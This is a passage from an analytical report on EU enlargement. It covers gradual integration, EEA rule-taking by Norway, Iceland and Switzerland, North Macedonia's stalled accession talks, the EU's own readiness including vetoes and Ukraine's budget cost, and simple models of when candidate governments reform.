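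Thresholds have drawbacks too. If a tenth of a point brought a large increase in funding, governments would pressure the officials who write the assessments, and those officials might soften a judgement to avoid a political crisis. An average can also hide weak courts. North Macedonia scored 3.2 overall but only 2.7 for the rule of law and rights. The value of the model would therefore depend a good deal on how high a separate minimum it set for the fundamentals cluster.

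### What the EU has adopted

The EU has opened its market sector by sector, without stages. Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia have joined the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), in which people and companies can transfer euros quickly and cheaply. Von der Leyen said this could save the region up to €500 million a year, according to The Brussels Times' *Von der Leyen optimistic about Western Balkans' EU future after summit*. Libnanews' *Western Balkans* (2026) points out that joining did not mean adopting the euro, and that customers benefit only if their bank takes part.

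Travellers from Ukraine and Moldova have been able to use their phones in the EU at domestic prices since January 2026. Talks with Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Kosovo on the same arrangement began in October. The EU has gone much further in research. Most candidate countries pay into the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and their universities compete for its grants on much the same terms as universities in member states.

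Each of these benefits requires a country to adopt the EU's rules for the sector concerned. To join SEPA, for example, a country must align its laws on payments and money laundering with the EU's, but it doesn't have to make its courts more independent of the government. Serbia could therefore join SEPA while its record on democracy was getting worse, although under the staged model its overall score would have kept it out of the first stage.

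The Commission presented a common framework for such access on 4 November 2026. According to Calea Europeană's *Extinderea UE* (2026), it covers energy, transport, digital technology, defence and other strategic sectors. The Commission will hold a "gradual integration dialogue" with each candidate, starting in the first quarter of 2027, to review existing arrangements and look for new ones. In Interfax-Ukraine's *EU candidate countries could integrate into bloc structures before accession* (2026), Kos said the approach would reinforce accession rather than replace it.

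The framework builds on proposals that the Commission made on 6 October. Under these, access would depend on a country's progress towards membership and its readiness in the sector. The EU could withdraw access, and Turkey could apply for it on the same conditions as the others, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU proposes gradual integration for candidate countries*. The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026) notes that the proposals are not legally binding. The member states still have to approve any new access.

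Under the Commission's version, candidates would get a place in the institutions much later than under the staged model. According to Mondaq (2026), a country could send a non-voting observer to the European Council and a delegation of observers to the Parliament, and shadow a commissioner, but only after it had provisionally closed all its chapters. The staged model would let a country observe some bodies while it was still only moderately prepared. The Commission's version is easier for member states to accept, but it gives a candidate's politicians little experience of EU decision-making while they are still deciding whether to reform.

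An earlier draft also set foreign policy conditions for cooperation on sensitive technologies. UNN's *EU to propose opening the single market to accession candidates* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the draft named artificial intelligence, semiconductors and quantum technology among the sectors for closer cooperation. To take part, a candidate would have to cooperate on export controls, foreign investment screening and technology protection. If it did not, the EU would reduce its access.

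### Supercomputers and AI Factories

Candidates already share some of the EU's computing power through EuroHPC, a joint body that buys and runs supercomputers. The EU and the participating states finance it, with some private money. A state outside the EU can join if it takes part in the relevant EU funding programmes and contributes to the costs. Albania, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia and Turkey have done so. They sit on its governing board, and their researchers can apply for time on its machines.

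EuroHPC also runs AI Factories, centres that combine a supercomputer with data and technical help for companies and researchers developing AI. In October 2025 it chose 13 "antennas", which give users in other countries remote access to a factory's computers. Six are outside the EU, in Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In Avaz's *Fon der Lajen*, von der Leyen says companies from across the Western Balkans will be able to use the antennas in Serbia and North Macedonia.

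EuroHPC is the closest thing in enlargement policy to a joint AI project that admits states in stages, but joining it is hardly a stage of EU accession. Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which are not candidates, have the same kind of AI Factory Antenna as Serbia. The conditions for hosting one are mostly financial and technical, so Serbia could do so even though the Commission was dissatisfied with its reforms. These conditions make it easy for states to join but give EuroHPC little influence over how they govern themselves.

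Remote access to a supercomputer is far easier to withdraw than a donated machine, because the owner can stop a user from logging in. But blocking logins does not stop the user from using model weights they have already downloaded.

### Do early benefits weaken the reason to finish?

The main worry about gradual integration is that candidates, or the EU, will come to accept it in place of membership. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Accelerate the accessions* warns that gradual integration could leave candidates in limbo indefinitely, and recommends that the EU concentrate on admitting the countries that are nearly ready. By contrast, Agence Europe's *Austria and four other countries call on Commission to set out options* reports that five member states (Austria, Czechia, Italy, Slovakia and Slovenia) say gradual integration has proved useful against "reform fatigue" and that candidates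 need attractive incentives to keep reforming.

Both can be right, depending on how far away membership is. In the earlier example of a government 15 years from entry, complying was worth about 6 today. If the EU instead offers 30 of membership's 100 in three years, and complying raises the chance of getting this part by 80 percentage points, complying is worth about 17.5 today for the early part and about 4 for the remaining 70. The total of about 21.5 is roughly three and a half times as much as before.

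The result changes when entry is only two years away and complying raises the chance of it by 0.7. A government that has received nothing gains about 57 by complying. One that already has the first 30 can gain only 70 more, so complying is worth about 40. If making the last reform means losing 45, only the first government will make it. The EU can correct this only if it can credibly threaten to take back the early benefits. If refusing the reform raised the chance of losing them by 0.5, complying would be worth another 15, and the second government would comply too.

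Money is the easiest benefit to withdraw, because the Commission can withhold the next instalment without a unanimous vote. Market access is harder to withdraw. If the EU removed a country from SEPA, banks and companies on both sides would have to change how they trade. The EU has kept its customs union with Turkey throughout Turkey's backsliding, partly because EU exporters benefit from it.

Turkey's history is also some evidence against the worry. It had the customs union from the end of 1995 and still made its most difficult reforms between 2001 and 2004, so early access to the market did not remove its interest in joining. (Norway has had most of the single market since 1994 and has stayed out of the EU, but it was rich and democratic already.)

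North Macedonia offers the best test of whether early benefits sustain reform. Albania and Montenegro expect to join soon, so they might have reformed without the Growth Plan. North Macedonia doesn't expect to join soon, yet it has earned several payments. But it had completed a much smaller share of its reforms than the other two, and in its 2025 reports the Commission raised North Macedonia's ratings in only two of 33 chapters. The money seems to have kept some reform going without making up for the missing prospect of membership.

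The present benefits are too small to replace membership for most candidates. The Western Balkans have about 17 million people. If the EU paid out every grant planned under the Growth Plan and the maximum of €9 billion it set aside for the region under IPA III, the total would be roughly €105 per person a year. Croatia, which has joined, is due about €330 per person a year from the EU's regional development funds alone. A government that settled for gradual integration would give up most of the money as well as its vote. The limbo that ECFR fears is therefore more likely to start with the member states than with the candidates, because gradual integration lets member states offer candidates something without deciding whether to admit them.

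## How do states fare that take rules without a vote?

A candidate that joins the EU's payments area has to apply EU payment rules it had no vote in making. Political scientists call this rule-taking. Candidates accept it because they hope to become members and get a vote. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have taken most of the single market's rules this way since the mid-1990s without joining the EU. They are rich, stable democracies, so their conditions have been fairly favourable.

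### How an EU law reaches Norway

The three countries take part in the single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), an agreement with the EU that leaves out most farming and fisheries policy. Norwegians voted against joining the EU in 1972 and 1994, and the EEA became a compromise that nearly all of Norway's parties could accept.

EFTA's *How EU law becomes EEA law* describes how new EU laws enter the EEA agreement. (EFTA, the European Free Trade Association, consists of the three EEA countries and Switzerland.) While the Commission is drafting a law, experts from the three countries sit in its working groups, and their governments can send comments. But the three countries have no vote when the Council and the Parliament adopt the law. EFTA officials then draft a decision to add it to the agreement, with any adjustments the three countries need. The Commission reviews the draft,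 and the Council must also approve any substantial adjustments. A joint committee of the three countries' ambassadors and Commission officials then adopts the decision. If it requires changes to national law, the national parliaments must also approve it.

The three countries therefore have most influence while a law is being drafted. The *Agreement on the European Economic Area* obliges the Commission to seek advice from their experts "in the same way" as it does from members' experts. This helps Norway when it knows more than others about a subject or wants the same thing as several members. But unlike member governments, it has no vote to trade for support on another law.

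### Refusing a law, or delaying it

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein may refuse a law, but they must take a single position in the joint committee, so a refusal by one stops the law for all three. The committee then has at least six months to find a solution. If it fails, the part of the agreement that the law affects is normally provisionally suspended after another six months, although people and companies keep the rights they have already acquired. The committee assesses which part the law affects, so a government cannot be sure in advance how much market access it would lose by refusing.

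Norway has been very reluctant to use its right to refuse EU rules under the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement. The EEA Review Committee's *Outside and Inside* (2012), an official Norwegian review, found that the agreement had taken in more than 6,000 EU acts since 1992. Norwegian politicians had proposed refusing 17 of them, but Norway had never done so. A refusal seemed close at the time because the Labour-led government had decided to reject an EU directive on postal services, but a new government accepted the directive after the 2013 election.

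Delay is much more common than refusal. In September 2026 a Commission official warned the three countries that they were breaking the agreement by adopting laws late, according to Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard*. An Armenian version of the report puts the backlog at a record 671 acts, up from 506 in 2014. Norway properly incorporated the postal directive only in 2016, six years after the deadline, and Iceland took until 2025 to adopt an EU food law from 2002.

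The backlog has grown partly because the EU is producing more law. EFTA registered 807 new acts in 2025, against 300 to 400 a year a decade earlier. Relative to the amount of new law, the backlog has shrunk, from well over a year's worth in 2014 to about ten months' worth now. The EU has nevertheless become less patient. Unnamed sources in Brussels told the Norwegian news agency NTB that the EU now says no when Norway asks to cooperate in new areas (Teknisk Ukeblad's *EU øker presset på Norge*). Norway has tried for years to join the EU's health and satellite programmes. If the sources are right, the EU can penalise delay without suspending any part of the agreement.

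A dispute over EU energy law broke up Norway's governing coalition in January 2025, when the Centre Party left because Labour wanted to adopt more of it. The party's leader, Trygve Slagsvold Vedum, blamed high electricity prices on power cables to Germany and England and said EU rules prevented Norway from controlling its exports, according to Euronews. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said Norway would adopt three of eight energy directives and leave out the rest (MNI's *POWER*). Five energy directives were still pending in spring 2026.

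### Norway's verdict on its own arrangement

The EEA Review Committee estimated that Norway had adopted about three-quarters of all EU legislation, often more effectively than member states had. *EEA at 30*, from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), estimates that taking part in the single market has raised Norway's real income by about 2 to 6 per cent. The EEA agreement also protects Norwegian companies and workers in the EU much better than an ordinary trade agreement would.

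But the 2012 review described the lack of a vote as the most problematic aspect of the arrangement, one that Norway accepts in exchange for the benefits. A second official committee reported in 2024, and the Norwegian government's *The Committee’s main findings, assessments and recommendations* describes the EEA as having produced "a surplus in benefits, but a deficit in co-determination". It also calls Norway's lack of political influence a growing democratic problem. The EU now uses market rules to pursue climate and security policy too, so Norway must adopt rules on subjects that few people expected the agreement to cover.

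Norway's democratic institutions have had some role in the arrangement. Parliament voted on 287 EU matters between 1992 and 2011 and agreed to 265 of them unanimously. Every government since 1994 has accepted the EEA, and polls show a fairly clear and stable majority in favour of it. This is good reason to think that Norwegians consent to the arrangement, but perhaps not to much of what it contains. Both reviews found that the public knew little about the rules and seldom debated them. The 2024 committee considered this a democratic problem in itself, according to the University of Oslo, whose researchers served as its secretariat.

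### Iceland votes to stay outside

Iceland applied to join the EU in 2009, after its banks collapsed, and suspended the talks in 2013. In a referendum on 29 August 2026, 52.8 per cent voted against resuming them, on a turnout of 82.5 per cent (Simsek 2026, *Iceland government respects EU referendum ‘No’ vote, prime minister says*). Prime Minister Kristrún Frostadóttir, who had supported new talks, said her government would not raise membership again.

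Opponents of EU membership argued that Iceland already had access to the single market through the EEA. They also feared that joining would open Icelandic waters to foreign fleets, and about 90 per cent of companies in the fishing industry were against it (Mint's *'Fishing, sovereignty and economic policy'*). Many Icelanders evidently valued control over fishing, which the EEA leaves to them, more than a vote in Brussels. The result is some evidence that early access to the market can make membership less attractive, at least to a rich country that would have to give up something it values.

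### Switzerland's attempt to choose its rules

Swiss voters rejected EEA membership in December 1992 by less than one percentage point. Switzerland then negotiated separate agreements with the EU on subjects such as free movement, transport and product testing. Most of these agreements change only when both sides agree, which gives Switzerland more control over them than Norway has over the EEA. The EU came to dislike this because Swiss companies could use parts of its market while Swiss rules fell behind the EU's.

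From 2014 Switzerland and the EU negotiated a framework agreement that would have required Switzerland to keep up with EU law and provided a way to settle disputes. The Swiss government ended the talks in May 2021 after failing to agree with the EU on protecting Swiss wages and on the welfare rights of EU citizens living in Switzerland.

The EU then refused to let Switzerland join the Horizon Europe research programme as an associated country. Researchers at Swiss universities could no longer win European Research Council grants while working in Switzerland, or lead most EU-funded joint projects. The Swiss government paid for replacement grants, but these lacked the European competition that gave the originals much of their prestige. The EU was using access to research funding to get its way on wages and welfare, which had little to do with research. A country with many separate agreements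 finds this kind of pressure hard to prevent.

Switzerland returned to negotiations in March 2024 and completed them that December. The loss of research funding probably contributed, as did the gradual loss of market access. Swiss makers of medical devices, for example, lost easy access to the EU market in 2021, when the two sides failed to update the relevant agreement.

#### The new agreements

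Under the new package, Switzerland would adopt new EU rules as they appear in the sectors the agreements cover (dynamic adoption). Swiss officials would help shape the rules at an early stage but would not vote on them. The Swiss parliament could still reject a rule, as could Swiss voters in a referendum.

A joint tribunal would settle any dispute that Switzerland and the EU could not resolve themselves. If it needed to know what a piece of EU law means, it would have to ask the EU's Court of Justice and then decide the case itself (Libnanews' *EU–Switzerland*). If Switzerland lost and refused to comply, the EU could take compensatory measures, such as suspending part of a market agreement. These would have to be proportionate, and Switzerland could ask the tribunal to check this.

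The Swiss package would make Switzerland more like Norway, but with better protection against excessive penalties. In the EEA, a joint committee assesses which part of the agreement is affected when a state refuses to adopt a rule, and the EU makes up half of that committee. Under the Swiss package, a tribunal could rule that a penalty imposed by the EU was excessive.

Opponents are not reassured, and Hannes Germann, a senator from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, asked what sovereign country hands important parts of its lawmaking to others and then pays for it (Swissinfo's *Swiss senators flex muscles over EU treaty package*). Supporters answer that the existing agreements will lose their value if Switzerland refuses to update them. The Norwegian committee's 2024 findings offer some support for this. It found that Switzerland's older arrangements gave neither side a stable basis for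 cooperation, and it thought the EU would be unlikely to accept such arrangements today.

#### Where approval stands

Switzerland and the EU signed most of the agreements on 2 March 2026. In its autumn session the Swiss Senate voted for the package in principle by 29 votes to 15, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package*. The Senate then approved the part that updates the existing agreements and sent it to the lower house. The European Parliament gave its consent on 25 November by 584 votes to 13, with 60 abstentions, but the Council still has to conclude the agreements.

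The lower house has not yet decided what kind of referendum to hold. The government wants to require only a majority of voters, but two committees of the lower house disagree about whether to require a majority of the cantons as well. The cantonal requirement would give small rural cantons far more weight than their share of the population, so the package could fail even if most voters supported it. Cantonal governments backed the package by 21 votes to 4 in October 2025 (Swissinfo's *Swiss cantons back EU treaty package*), but their voters may disagree.

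The EU has restored Swiss research access without waiting for the outcome. A separate agreement on Horizon Europe and other programmes already applies provisionally, with effect from January 2025. Swiss universities could lose this access if the wider package fails.

### What candidates object to

Norway and Switzerland have some bargaining power when they take EU rules. A poorer country that depends on the EU's market and wants its funds has fewer alternatives and would lose far more than the EU if the talks failed. Critics therefore call conditionality asymmetric and, in practice, imposed.

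Candidates complain that they cannot negotiate the terms of entry, that the EU asks them to meet standards some members do not meet, and that it adds new conditions after they have met the old ones. Turkey's government has long accused the EU of double standards. North Macedonia is a good test of these complaints because it changed its name to advance its bid.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2005 | The country, then called Macedonia, becomes a candidate |
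| 2009 | The Commission recommends opening talks; Greece objects to the country's name |
| June 2018 | The Prespa Agreement with Greece settles the name dispute |
| February 2019 | The name North Macedonia takes effect |
| October 2019 | France blocks the opening of talks |
| March 2020 | EU leaders agree to open talks |
| November 2020 | Bulgaria blocks the negotiating framework |
| July 2022 | A compromise lifts Bulgaria's veto, and talks formally begin |
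| December 2023 | Screening ends |
| November 2026 | No cluster is open |

#### The name change and the French veto

Greece had argued that the name Macedonia implied a claim to its northern region of the same name. In a referendum in September 2018, more than 90 per cent of those who voted supported the agreement, but turnout was only about 37 per cent, partly because opponents had called for a boycott. Prime Minister Zoran Zaev went ahead, and parliament changed the constitution in January 2019 with the help of several opposition members. This was a politically difficult concession for Zaev because it concerned how citizens describe their country and divided them deeply.

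North Macedonia got one of the two rewards it wanted. It joined NATO in March 2020, but in October 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France had refused to open EU talks. Macron argued that the EU first had to reform itself and its accession procedure, so North Macedonia could do nothing to satisfy him. The European Commission had recommended opening talks, and its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, called the refusal a historic mistake.

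France's objections led the EU to revise its accession methodology in 2020, and EU leaders then agreed to open talks. The delay lasted only five months, but voters learned from it that their country could make its hardest concession and still be refused.

#### The Bulgarian veto

Bulgaria was the first country to recognise Macedonia's independence, but it disputes much of Macedonia's account of its own history. It regards Macedonian as a form of Bulgarian and claims some of the same national heroes. The two countries signed a friendship treaty in 2017 and set up a commission of historians to discuss their differences. In November 2020 Bulgaria blocked the negotiating framework, arguing that North Macedonia was not honouring the treaty.

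In 2022 France brokered a compromise in which Bulgaria lifted its veto and North Macedonia agreed to name Bulgarians in its constitution alongside the communities already listed, such as Albanians and Turks. About 3,500 people called themselves Bulgarian in the 2021 census. The EU will not open the first cluster until North Macedonia's parliament passes the amendment by a two-thirds majority.

The government that accepted the compromise never had those votes. VMRO-DPMNE, which won the 2024 election, had campaigned against the amendment. In November 2026 the Commission reported that nobody had tried to pass it. The historians' commission had met four times between September 2025 and March 2026 without concrete results, according to Fakti.bg's *North Macedonian media comment on EC report*.

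Albania began accession talks on the same day as North Macedonia, in July 2022. The EU kept the two bids together until September 2024, so Albania waited too, but it has since opened every cluster. Blockmans and Emerson's scores for 2025 put North Macedonia slightly ahead of Albania overall, so level of preparation cannot explain why North Macedonia has opened none.

North Macedonia is also partly responsible for the delay. The Commission found no progress against corruption in 2026 and criticised delays that let high-level cases expire, according to Albeu's *European Commission report on North Macedonia*. The amendment would open the first cluster but would not make any court more independent. The dispute may also suit the government, which can blame Bulgaria for the stalled process and draw attention away from its own record.

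### How good is the EU's reply?

EU officials say that joining is voluntary and that the EU has to protect its rules. They also deny that Bulgaria is still blocking the talks. Gert Jan Koopman, the Commission's senior official for enlargement, said North Macedonia "is not blocked by a member state" but is unwilling to do what it knows is necessary (Fakti.bg's *Why North Macedonia Is Treading Water on Its Path to the EU*). In his view, the amendment is now a condition that the country accepted in its negotiating framework.

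The reply best answers the complaint that the terms are not negotiable. The single market works because companies face the same rules everywhere, and it would soon stop working if each newcomer could rewrite them. Candidates can still negotiate transitional periods, and unlike Norway, they get a vote on later rules once they join. The claim that candidates are free to stay out is less convincing. The Norwegian committee found that the EU increasingly rejects special arrangements for individual countries, and a poor country that stays out may have to adopt many EU rules anyway to sell its goods.

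The EU can reasonably defend a double standard by saying that it has to be strict before a country joins because it will have less influence afterwards. This would justify testing a candidate's courts more thoroughly than a member's, but it is a weaker defence of Bulgaria's demand that North Macedonia amend its constitution. Bulgaria's own constitution names no ethnic minority, and the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly ruled against Bulgaria for refusing to register associations of people who identify as Macedonian. The amendment would do North Macedonia little harm, but the country has good reason to think that a member would not have to pass a similar one.

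The reply is weakest on conditions added later. A country can sensibly decide whether to join only if it knows the terms, and North Macedonia changed its name before Bulgaria's demand became one of them. The EU can point out that the friendship treaty dates from 2017 and that the EU has long required Western Balkan candidates to maintain good relations with their neighbours. Koopman is right that North Macedonia accepted the compromise, but it did so because it would otherwise have remained blocked. The dispute was also about medieval history and the origins of a language, which have very little to do with protecting the EU's rules.

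President Gordana Siljanovska-Davkova says her country wants no privileges or lower standards, only rules that apply consistently (*Rokas*). Her government wants a guarantee that the amendment will not lead to new demands from Bulgaria. This is a reasonable request after the name change. It is more reasonable still because Hungary continued its delays after Ukraine had passed the schools law Hungary wanted. The EU could promise not to add further bilateral conditions during the talks, if Bulgaria agreed. It could not promise more, because Bulgaria's parliament would still have to ratify the accession treaty.

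## Is the EU itself ready for new members?

When EU leaders set the Copenhagen criteria in 1993, they also called the Union's "capacity to absorb new members, while maintaining the momentum of European integration" an important consideration. North Macedonia could, at least in principle, pass the amendment that Bulgaria wants, but no candidate can meet this condition, because absorption capacity depends on the EU's voting rules, budget and policies, which only the existing members can change.

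### From absorption to integration capacity

The concern was older than the Copenhagen criteria. Riccardi reports in *Parallelism introduced between EU enlargement and consolidation is a move forward* that Jacques Delors, then the Commission's president, said the Commission had raised the problem of the EU's effectiveness at a summit in Lisbon in June 1992. EU leaders largely set the problem aside while they decided whom to admit.

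The question returned in 2006, after French and Dutch voters had rejected the proposed EU constitution and talks with Turkey had begun. Agence Europe's *Final text no longer describes EU absorption capacity as accession criterion* reports that Austria's chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel, wanted a definition of absorption capacity and "not vague phrases". The Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso, assured candidates that there were no new criteria and that countries that respected the Copenhagen criteria could join.

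That November the Commission renamed the idea "integration capacity". The term meant the EU's ability to take in members at a given time without endangering the aims of its treaties. It covered institutions, policies and the budget, but the Commission set no threshold for any of the three. At the December summit, Angela Merkel said the existing institutions could not run an enlarged EU properly, while France's president, Jacques Chirac, wanted to protect the common farm policy, according to Agence Europe.

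The earlier inequality shows how this condition affects a candidate. Let r be the chance that the EU considers itself ready in time. It lowers the chance of entry in the same proportion whether or not the government complies, so the government now complies if

V × d^t × r × (p − q) > C

In the first example, complying was worth about 41, so the government accepted a loss of 30. If r is one half, complying is worth about 21, which is less than the loss, and the government refuses. A known delay reduces the value of complying by less. If the members were certain to be ready but needed two more years, complying would be worth about 33, and the government would still comply.

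### Votes and vetoes in a larger EU

The EU passes most of its laws by qualified majority. The table compares today's EU with one that also includes Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine, the four most advanced candidates. It uses an assumed population of about 38 million for Ukraine.

| | 27 members | 31 members |
|---|---|---|
| States needed to pass a law | 15 | 18 |
| States that can block a law by number alone | 13 | 14 |
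| Population that four or more states need to block a law | About 158 million | About 173 million |
| Germany's share of the population | 18.6% | 16.9% |
| Ukraine's share of the population | – | 7.7% |
| Governments with a veto where unanimity applies | 27 | 31 |

Enlargement would make it harder for large western states to block a law. Germany, France, Austria and Denmark together have about 37 per cent of the EU's population, which is enough to block one today. In an EU of 31 members, their share would fall to about 34 per cent, which is too little. The number of formerly communist members would rise from 11 to 15, one more than needed to block a law by number alone. These states often disagree, as Poland and Hungary have over Ukraine, but most share an interest in generous regional funding.

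Majority voting would still work with 31 members. Unanimity is more of a problem because sanctions, tax and the long-term budget require it, and a small state's veto counts as much as a large one's. The addition of four vetoes matters less than which governments hold them. France, Germany and the Netherlands worry that a new member could change its government and then block EU policies as Hungary did under Orbán, according to a Politico report relayed in European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026).

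### What Ukraine would cost

In October 2023 the Financial Times reported an internal estimate by the Council's staff that membership would entitle Ukraine to about €186 billion over seven years. In March 2024 economists at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, put the cost at €110 billion to €136 billion. Both estimates applied the rules of the EU's 2021–2027 budget.

The estimates by the Council's staff and Bruegel differ most on cohesion funds, which pay for development in poorer regions. The Council's staff allotted Ukraine €61 billion and Bruegel about €32 billion. EU rules limit these funds to 2.3 per cent of GDP a year for the poorest members. €61 billion over seven years would fall within that limit only if Ukraine's GDP were nearly €380 billion, about twice its actual size. The Council's staff therefore seem not to have applied the limit, which makes Bruegel's estimate more realistic.

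The two estimates for farm payments are closer, at about €97 billion and €85 billion. The EU pays most farm support by area, and Ukraine has about 41 million hectares of farmland, far more than any member.

Even the higher total is only about 15 per cent of a seven-year budget of roughly €1.2 trillion, and amounts to about €60 a year for each EU resident. Member states are more divided over how the cost would be shared than over its size. The Council's staff calculated that farm payments to existing members would fall by about a fifth if the budget did not grow, and that many states which now receive more than they pay would become net contributors. The Robert Schuman Foundation, a French research centre, expects governments to resist faster access for candidates as long as it is unclear who will gain and who will lose.

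Both estimates also describe full membership under rules that the members can change. When ten states joined in 2004, their farmers started on 25 per cent of normal direct payments and did not reach 100 per cent until 2013. The average over the first seven years was 44 per cent. A similar schedule would greatly reduce the initial cost of admitting Ukraine, though Ukraine would have to agree to it.

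### The Franco-German report of 2023

In early 2023 the French and German governments asked twelve experts how the EU could prepare for more members. Their report, *Sailing on High Seas*, appeared that September and concluded that neither the EU's institutions nor its policies were ready. The experts proposed that the EU should be ready by 2030 and that candidates should aim for the same year.

The experts recommended that the EU move all its remaining policy decisions to majority voting before admitting new members, though a state could still appeal to a vital national interest. To reassure smaller members, they proposed changing the threshold for a qualified majority from 55 per cent of states and 65 per cent of the population to 60 per cent of each. They also wanted a larger budget and majority votes on the intermediate steps of accession.

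Some of this required treaty change, which every member has to ratify. The group offered several ways to change the treaties, but a government that valued its veto could refuse them all. The group's date of 2030 was still useful to candidates because it turned an indefinite condition into a deadline.

### The Commission's answer in October 2026

Von der Leyen promised in September 2023 that the Commission would review how enlargement would affect each EU policy. The Commission took three years to deliver it. According to The New Union Post (2025), an official explained one of the delays by saying that EU reform ranked third in urgency, after defence and the next long-term budget.

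The Commission published the reviews on 6 October 2026. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană pregătește UE pentru o Uniune extinsă cu 30+ membri* quotes Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, as saying the EU was clearly able to take in new members and already prepared in most policy areas. The Commission thinks the existing treaties, together with the accession treaties, are sufficient. It also believes its proposed 2028–2034 budget could pay for new members without the EU giving up existing priorities, The Brussels Times reports.

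Farming is the main exception. The Commission wants "targeted arrangements" that would significantly limit Ukraine's farm support and its access to the EU market for sensitive products, while helping it regain customers outside Europe. According to the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT, the Commission's reasons are the scale, structure and very high productivity of Ukrainian agriculture. Mondaq reports that Ukraine has suggested it will not accept restrictions on its participation in the single market.

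The Commission also raised the possibility of having fewer commissioners, and proposed stronger safeguards against new members that break their commitments.

#### Fewer vetoes during accession talks

The Commission proposed that member states use qualified majority voting for intermediate decisions in accession talks, such as opening clusters. According to DTT-NET's *EU leaders task officials with shaping enlargement ‘proposals’* (2026), the idea also covers closing clusters, but each member would keep its veto over the start and end of the talks. Every member would still have to ratify the accession treaty.

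The number of decisions that require unanimity affects a candidate's chances far more than four extra members would. If each government has a one-in-a-thousand chance of blocking any given decision, independently of the others, a candidate that needs 70 unanimous decisions has a 15 per cent chance of avoiding a veto with 27 members and an 11 per cent chance with 31. If only five decisions need unanimity, the chance is about 87 per cent with 27 members and 86 per cent with 31.

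One government with one grievance can use its veto repeatedly, so in practice vetoes are not independent. Majority voting would have helped Ukraine against Orbán. When Hungary blocked the Council's conclusions on enlargement in December 2025, the other 26 members supported the text, according to Agence Europe's *26 EU Member States reiterate their support for enlargement process*. Under majority voting, 26 votes would easily have been enough to open a cluster.

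It would do less for Montenegro, because Croatia could hold its objections until the end of the talks. North Macedonia might not benefit at all, since the amendment that Bulgaria wants is already part of its agreed negotiating framework. A veto at the end, after years of reform, would also hurt a candidate more. But a government may find it harder to use one then, when the other members have put so much work into the candidate's entry.

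The members would have to agree unanimously to give up these vetoes. Таралеж described a leaked draft that included an "emergency brake" for a government that saw a vital national interest at risk. Such a brake might persuade reluctant governments to accept the change, but it could also restore the veto in practice unless the other members could eventually override the brake.

### How governments responded

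EU leaders discussed the proposals in Brussels on 15 October and "took note" of them, according to Europa Press's *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación*. They repeated that both the EU and its future members must be ready when those members join. They asked the Council to analyse the proposals but, as Таралеж reports, set no deadline for a decision.

The leaders used their existing vetoes on the text. Croatia's prime minister, Andrej Plenković, presented his country's demands on Montenegro, and the final version dropped the aim of closing all of Montenegro's chapters by the end of the year. Hungary and Bulgaria asked to remove the words "as soon as possible" from the passages on opening Ukraine's and Moldova's remaining clusters, according to Moise (2026) in *UE își temperează calendarul extinderii*.

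Some member states want to reduce vetoes, but support is not unanimous. In September, eleven states, including France, Germany and Romania, asked the EU's foreign policy chief to look at ways of limiting vetoes in foreign policy, Calea Europeană reports. At the presentation of the reviews, Kos said member states had rejected a more radical idea called "reverse membership", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Commissioner Kos*. Under that idea, a country would join first and gain most of its rights later.

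Farming caused less immediate trouble than some had expected. France and Poland publicly ruled out blocking the cluster that covers it, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Draft EU summit conclusions reveal what leaders will and will not say*. But opening the cluster does not commit them to any particular level of payments.

The budget is also unsettled. The Irish presidency of the Council had suggested cutting €141 billion from the Commission's proposal, but the Greek site Enikos reports that leaders considered the plan no longer viable after the summit. António Costa, the European Council's president, took over the negotiations. Stol.it's *EU macht Westbalkan-Staaten Hoffnung auf Aufnahme* reports that at a summit with the Western Balkans in late November, he and von der Leyen pointed to the work on Montenegro's treaty and to new talks on gradual integration. Both can go ahead without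 changing how member states vote.

### A legitimate limit or a movable excuse?

Member states have good reason to consider whether the EU is ready to enlarge. Membership would be worth less to a candidate if enlargement left the EU unable to pay its subsidies or make decisions. Voters in existing member states also have a right to know what enlargement will cost them.

The EU has fairly applied a condition on its own readiness before. After Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in June 2008, Sarkozy said that the EU could not enlarge further without it. The treaty, which extended majority voting, took effect in December 2009, and Croatia joined in 2013. Croatia could not control whether Ireland ratified the treaty, but it knew what the members were waiting for and could see when they had met the condition.

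France's 2019 veto of accession talks with North Macedonia is better evidence for the sceptics. Macron had demanded reform of the EU itself, but the members agreed to open the talks after changing only the accession procedure, so internal reform cannot have been essential at that stage.

The present condition looks more like Macron's than Sarkozy's. The leaders have not said which reforms would make the EU ready or when they will adopt them, even though the Commission has told them that no treaty change is necessary. Janis Emmanouilidis of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, had already criticised them in December 2025 for calling for reforms without agreeing on concrete steps. In European Western Balkans' *European Council invites the Commission to present pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2025), he says this undermines Europe's credibility.

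Each government may still be sincere. France and Germany may want fewer vetoes before they admit more members, while other governments want to keep theirs. The result can be a condition that nobody fulfils, and for a candidate the effect on r is the same as if the members had invented it to keep the country out.

The excuse is least convincing for Montenegro, which has about 0.1 per cent of the EU's population. The EU could hardly claim it can't afford Montenegro, though it can reasonably worry about one more veto. Ukraine raises a real budget problem, which the Commission's farm limits would partly solve by making membership worth less to Ukraine. That could still be a good exchange. If the limits cut the value of membership from 100 to 80 but raised r from 0.5 to 0.8, complying in the earlier example would be worth about 26 instead of 21.

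## What holds a new member to its promises?

The EU uses a country's accession treaty to settle what it can still demand after the country joins. The limits the Commission wants on Ukraine's farm support, for example, would go into Ukraine's treaty. Once a country joins, the EU has already given its largest reward, which is membership. The new member has a vote and a share of the budget, and the EU has no procedure for expelling it.

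The earlier inequality therefore needs a new left-hand side. A government that is already in the EU complies if

P × s > C

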